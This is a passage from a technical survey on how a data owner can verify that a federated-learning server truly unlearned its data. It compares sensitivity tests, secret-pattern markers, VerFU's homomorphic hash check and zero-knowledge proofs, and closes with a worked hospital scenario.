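- *Which class did the server unlearn?* The verifier compares the sensitivity to each class before and after unlearning. If the sensitivity to the requested class changes by less than about 1%, the server probably ignored the request.
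- *How much did it unlearn?* The verifier trains several substitute models on different amounts of data to see how sensitivity changes. If 100 fewer dog pictures raise it by 3 units and the server's model shows a rise of 12, the server removed about 400.
- *Did it unlearn the right records?* The verifier compares the unlearned model's sensitivity to the requested records with its sensitivity to unseen ones. Lower sensitivity to the requested records suggests that they are still in the model.

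The class and record tests were right over 90% of the time on average. The estimated amounts were off by 4.8% on CIFAR-10, 6.8% on clothing pictures and 8.2% on faces. The class test took about 91 seconds on a face-recognition model, and the record test needed two measurements of about 45 seconds each. Each substitute model took 717 seconds to train, so training ten would take about two hours, but the verifier can reuse them.

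A test with 90% accuracy is useful for screening but not accurate enough to settle a dispute. Suppose 10 of 100 servers cheat, and the test misclassifies 10% of cheating servers and 10% of honest ones. It would flag nine cheating servers and nine honest ones, so half of the flagged servers would be honest.

*TruVRF* tested centrally trained models, and the verifier was a data supplier with plenty of computing power, test data and copies of the model from before and after unlearning. A participant leaving a federation also has both copies, but other participants may have kept training between the two, which could itself change the sensitivity. The record test suits a federation best because it needs only the new model and records the leaving participant never trained on. Performance fell slightly with approximate unlearning, and the largest drop was in the estimates of how much the server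 had removed.

### SMS and the link to genuine records

SMS (Wang and colleagues, September 2025) puts a secret pattern into genuine records, which ties the test to the data that the owner wants deleted. With an approximate unlearning method on CIFAR-10, the pattern check fell to zero. Accuracy on ordinary inputs was up to 0.3 points higher with SMS than without it, probably because learning to reproduce pictures helped the model classify them.

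A fainter pattern is harder for the owner to detect. On CIFAR-10, the owner could detect it in 98% of samples at full strength but in only 66% at a fifth of that strength, when it was nearly invisible. A visible pattern is less of a problem in a federation, where the server never sees the pictures.

Wang and colleagues argue that a missing pattern shows that the model has forgotten the record, because reproducing a whole picture takes far more information than attaching a false label to a trigger. This makes the pattern a more demanding marker, but, as they concede, an untrusted server might still remove the pattern and keep the rest of the record.

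SMS would also be awkward to introduce in a federation. All participants would have to train the shared model to reproduce its inputs, even though only a participant who leaves would use the test. In a federation of hospitals, the model would be trained to reproduce patients' scans, which could create a new privacy risk. Wang and colleagues tested SMS on a central server and did not examine this.

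### Proving the procedure instead of the result

Nguyen and colleagues distinguish correctness from completeness in their framework for verifiable federated unlearning. Unlearning is correct if the server followed the agreed procedure exactly, and complete if the data no longer influence the model. Cryptography can prove correctness, but this ensures completeness only if the agreed procedure removes the data's influence.

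Tests of the model's behaviour, by contrast, can give evidence of remaining influence from the deleted data, but Nguyen and colleagues point out that such tests cannot show whether the server ran the unlearning procedure.

Trusted hardware and shared ledgers are intermediate options. Trusted hardware can sign a report that the intended unlearning code was loaded into a protected part of a processor. The report does not guarantee that the code finished without interference, and the protected memory is often too small for a large model. A shared ledger can record requests and hashes of model versions so that nobody can alter them later, but it does not prove that those versions were computed correctly.

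### VerFU's check of the server's sum

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Client-Verifiable and Efficient Federated Unlearning in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks*, present VerFU, a scheme for devices that train a model through a drone-assisted server they do not trust. It works as follows:

1. *Keep a total.* Each participant adds up all the updates it has sent.
2. *Commit.* In the round when someone leaves, the remaining participants hash their current updates and the leaver hashes its total. Each one sends the server a sealed commitment to its hash, which it should not be able to change later.
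3. *Encrypt and upload.* They send their updates, and the leaver its total, in an encrypted form that the server can add and subtract without reading.
4. *Unlearn.* The server adds the remaining participants' updates and subtracts the leaver's total.
5. *Check.* The participants decrypt the result and open their commitments. The leaver combines the hashes and compares them with the hash of the result.

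The check works because the hash is homomorphic, meaning that multiplying hashes corresponds to adding the updates behind them:

$$h(m) = \prod_k g_k^{\,m_k}, \qquad h(a)\,h(b) = h(a+b)$$

Here $m_k$ is the $k$-th number in the update and the $g_k$ are public values. For example, suppose the update has only one number and $g = 2$. Two remaining participants send 3 and 4, and the leaver's total is 5, so the server should get 3 + 4 − 5 = 2. The three hashes are 8, 16 and 32, and 8 × 16 ÷ 32 = 4, which is the hash of 2. If the server subtracts only 2, it gets 5, whose hash is 32, and the leaver sees that this doesn't match 4. Real schemes use mathematical groups so large that nobody can feasibly find a false result with the same hash.

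With 10% of 500 devices leaving, VerFU's check took about 12 seconds. A zero-knowledge proof of training took between 1,831 and 24,747 seconds on the same datasets. This comparison favors VerFU, because the proof covers a whole training computation, while VerFU checks one sum. The 12 seconds also exclude encryption and decryption, which brought the total time for a device to between 2,033 and 2,108 seconds. Encryption also increased the data each device had to send from about 6 MB to 74 MB. All of these figures are for a small image classifier.

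### What the sum leaves unproved

VerFU's check can pass while a participant who has left still influences the model. Suppose the model is a single number that starts at 0. The leaver's data pull it towards 10, and the only other participant's data pull it towards 0. In each round, each participant sends an update equal to half the distance from the model to their own target, and the server averages the two updates.

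In round 1, the leaver's update is 5 and the other participant's is 0, so the model moves to 2.5. In round 2, their updates are 3.75 and −1.25, and the model moves to 3.75. The server then subtracts the leaver's share, which is half the sum of the leaver's two updates (8.75 / 2 = 4.375), and the model becomes −0.625. Without the leaver, it would have stayed at 0. The difference comes from the other participant's reaction to the leaver in round 2. The hash check still passes because −0.625 is the correct result of the agreed calculation.

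*Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, by Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, makes the same point about subtraction in centralised training, where deleted data still influence the model indirectly through later updates. Xu and colleagues measured VerFU's accuracy and overhead, but not how much the deleted data still influenced the model.

VerFU also has security gaps that matter to a federation worried about backdoors:

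- *A false total.* Xu and colleagues assume honest participants, and the protocol does not compare the leaver's total with its earlier uploads. A hostile leaver could ask the server to subtract a vector designed to plant a backdoor, and the check would pass. If participants published a hash in every round, the others could multiply the leaver's past hashes and compare the result with the hash of its total.
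- *A shared key.* All participants decrypt with the same private key. One that colludes with the server could read everyone's updates.
- *The setup.* Whoever generates the commitment parameters also gets a secret that allows false openings. The server should not be the one to do this.
- *Later rounds.* The server still has the leaver's encrypted total and could add it back in the next round. Only leavers run the check, so the remaining participants should run it too.

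### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a server convince others that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing private inputs. Eisenhofer and colleagues explain that proving the unlearning step alone is not enough, because a server could have trained the original model dishonestly, or could delete a record and add it again later.

Their protocol therefore requires a proof for every change to the model. When the server adds data, it proves that it trained on that data. When it deletes a record, it proves that it ran the agreed unlearning algorithm and that the record is no longer in the training set. Linking the proofs in a chain stops the server from adding the record back undetected.

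The agreed algorithm can be retraining, subtraction or training in reverse. A proof of retraining gives strong assurance that the record has no influence, but subtraction leaves the record's indirect influence in place even when it is proven. Eisenhofer and colleagues tested the protocol on linear regression, logistic regression and simple neural networks, with one server that held all the data. In a federation the server holds no data, so the participants would have to prove their own training.

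Such proofs take a lot of computation. In *Verifiable Integrity Claims for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, Rizzini, Esposito and colleagues (2026) reviewed 13 systems, most of them for proving that a server combined updates correctly. They consider this kind of proof fairly mature, but find that proofs of training still require heavy computation and rarely scale to modern models. The work to prove a sum grows with the number of participants times the size of the model, while the work to prove one participant's training grows with the number of passes over the data times the number of examples times the size of the model.

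The review excludes schemes based on homomorphic hashes for two reasons. Outsiders such as regulators often cannot check the result, because the check depends on secrets that only participants receive. The schemes also cannot prove that an update came from honest training on real data. The second objection applies fully to VerFU, but the first may be less serious because VerFU's hash parameters are public, so an auditor could repeat the check if participants supplied the decrypted sum.

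### The options side by side

| Option | What it adds to the shared model | Whom the leaver must trust | What a pass supports | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor marker | A working trigger until someone removes it | The server not to suppress the trigger | The model no longer responds to the trigger | 264 seconds; 0.5 points of accuracy |
| Erroneous samples | Mistakes on some hard records | The server not to single out the marked records | The marking has worn off or the server has removed it | 100 seconds; 2.8 points |
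| Forgettable samples | Extra training on some hard records | As above | As above | 10 seconds; 2.7 points |
| TruVRF's record test | Nothing | The server to supply the real model | The model reacts to the records as if they were new | About 91 seconds; wrong up to about one time in ten |
| SMS | A second task and a secret pattern | The server to train as agreed and not erase the pattern alone | The pattern in genuine records has gone | About 40% more training time |
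| VerFU | Nothing, if the leaver's total is genuine | The other participants and whoever set up the scheme | The server calculated the agreed sum | 12 seconds to check; over 2,000 with encryption |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Nothing | The cryptography, and the participants for any training without a proof | The server followed the agreed procedure | High, especially for proofs of training |

### Ten hospitals and one leaver

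This invented case shows how these differences affect a decision. Ten hospitals train a chest X-ray classifier on a server run by an outside company. Each hospital has 1,000 scans and takes part in every round, and the server uses plain averaging. After 100 rounds, one hospital leaves and asks for all its data to be unlearned.

The nine other hospitals should retrain from scratch if they can. Retraining removes the indirect influence that subtraction leaves behind, along with anything the departing hospital planted. Retraining on X-rays would take longer than the roughly two hours Gao and colleagues needed on CIFAR-10, but nine hospitals could probably finish within the legal deadline. The new model in that experiment may have lost accuracy because it had only the last 80 rounds to train, so the hospitals should allow for a full run.

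The best evidence for the leaver depends on whether the hospitals trust the company and whether secure aggregation hides their individual updates:

| Server | Secure aggregation | Option that survives | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Off | Retraining log and TruVRF's record test | False alarms and old copies of the model |
| Trusted | On | The same, with confirmation from the nine hospitals | A hostile backdoor from a remaining hospital |
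| Not trusted | Off | Retraining with hash-checked sums | The company keeps the leaver's old updates |
| Not trusted | On | Retraining with encrypted, hash-checked sums | Collusion between the company and a hospital |

If the server is trusted and doesn't use secure aggregation, the leaver mainly needs protection against mistakes. The company can supply a log of the retraining, and the leaver can run TruVRF's record test on its training scans and on some it held back. A planted marker would add risk for little extra information. The company can also screen uploads for backdoors or run Sanitizer, if it has the clean scans these methods require.

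With a trusted server and secure aggregation, the company can still retrain, and the nine hospitals can confirm that training restarted from a new model. But the company can no longer screen individual uploads, which makes a backdoor marker harder to justify.

*Untrusted server, no secure aggregation.* A backdoor marker is weak evidence here, because the company could recover the trigger and suppress it, and a fading marker would disappear anyway. The hospitals should check the company's sums instead. They can generate the starting model $w_0$ from a public random seed and publish a hash of every update. After $T$ rounds, the leaver can check the whole run at once:

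$$h\big(9\,(w_T - w_0)\big) = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\prod_{i=1}^{9} h\big(v_t^{(i)}\big)$$

where $w_T$ is the final model and $v_t^{(i)}$ is hospital $i$'s update in round $t$. If the two sides match, the final model contains the nine hospitals' updates and nothing else. Each hospital must also check the model it receives in every round, because the company could otherwise send out an old version and let its influence return through their training. This extends VerFU's check to a whole retraining run, which Xu and colleagues did not test. No such check can show that the company deleted the leaver's old updates, which might reveal something about its patients.

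If the server is untrusted and the hospitals use secure aggregation, the same hash check works, with VerFU's encryption to hide the updates. Secure aggregation would make a backdoor test more credible because the company can't easily isolate the trigger, but the hash check gives evidence about the whole retraining run without adding a backdoor. The hospitals should replace VerFU's shared key with one that several of them must use together, so that no single hospital can help the company read updates.

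In all four cases, the leaver still has to trust the nine hospitals to train on their own data and not to bring back an old model. Proving their training would take much more work than proving the company's sums. With five passes over 1,000 scans, the work for one hospital in one round grows as 5,000 times the size of the model, compared with nine times for the sum. Contracts and audits are therefore more realistic for this part, although these figures compare growth rather than running times.

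If the hospitals don't have the resources to retrain, the company can subtract the leaver's total, and the leaver can check the sum with VerFU. The others should first confirm that the total matches the leaver's past hashes. The hospitals should then record the unlearning as approximate, because the nine hospitals' own updates can still carry the leaver's influence even when the sum is correct.
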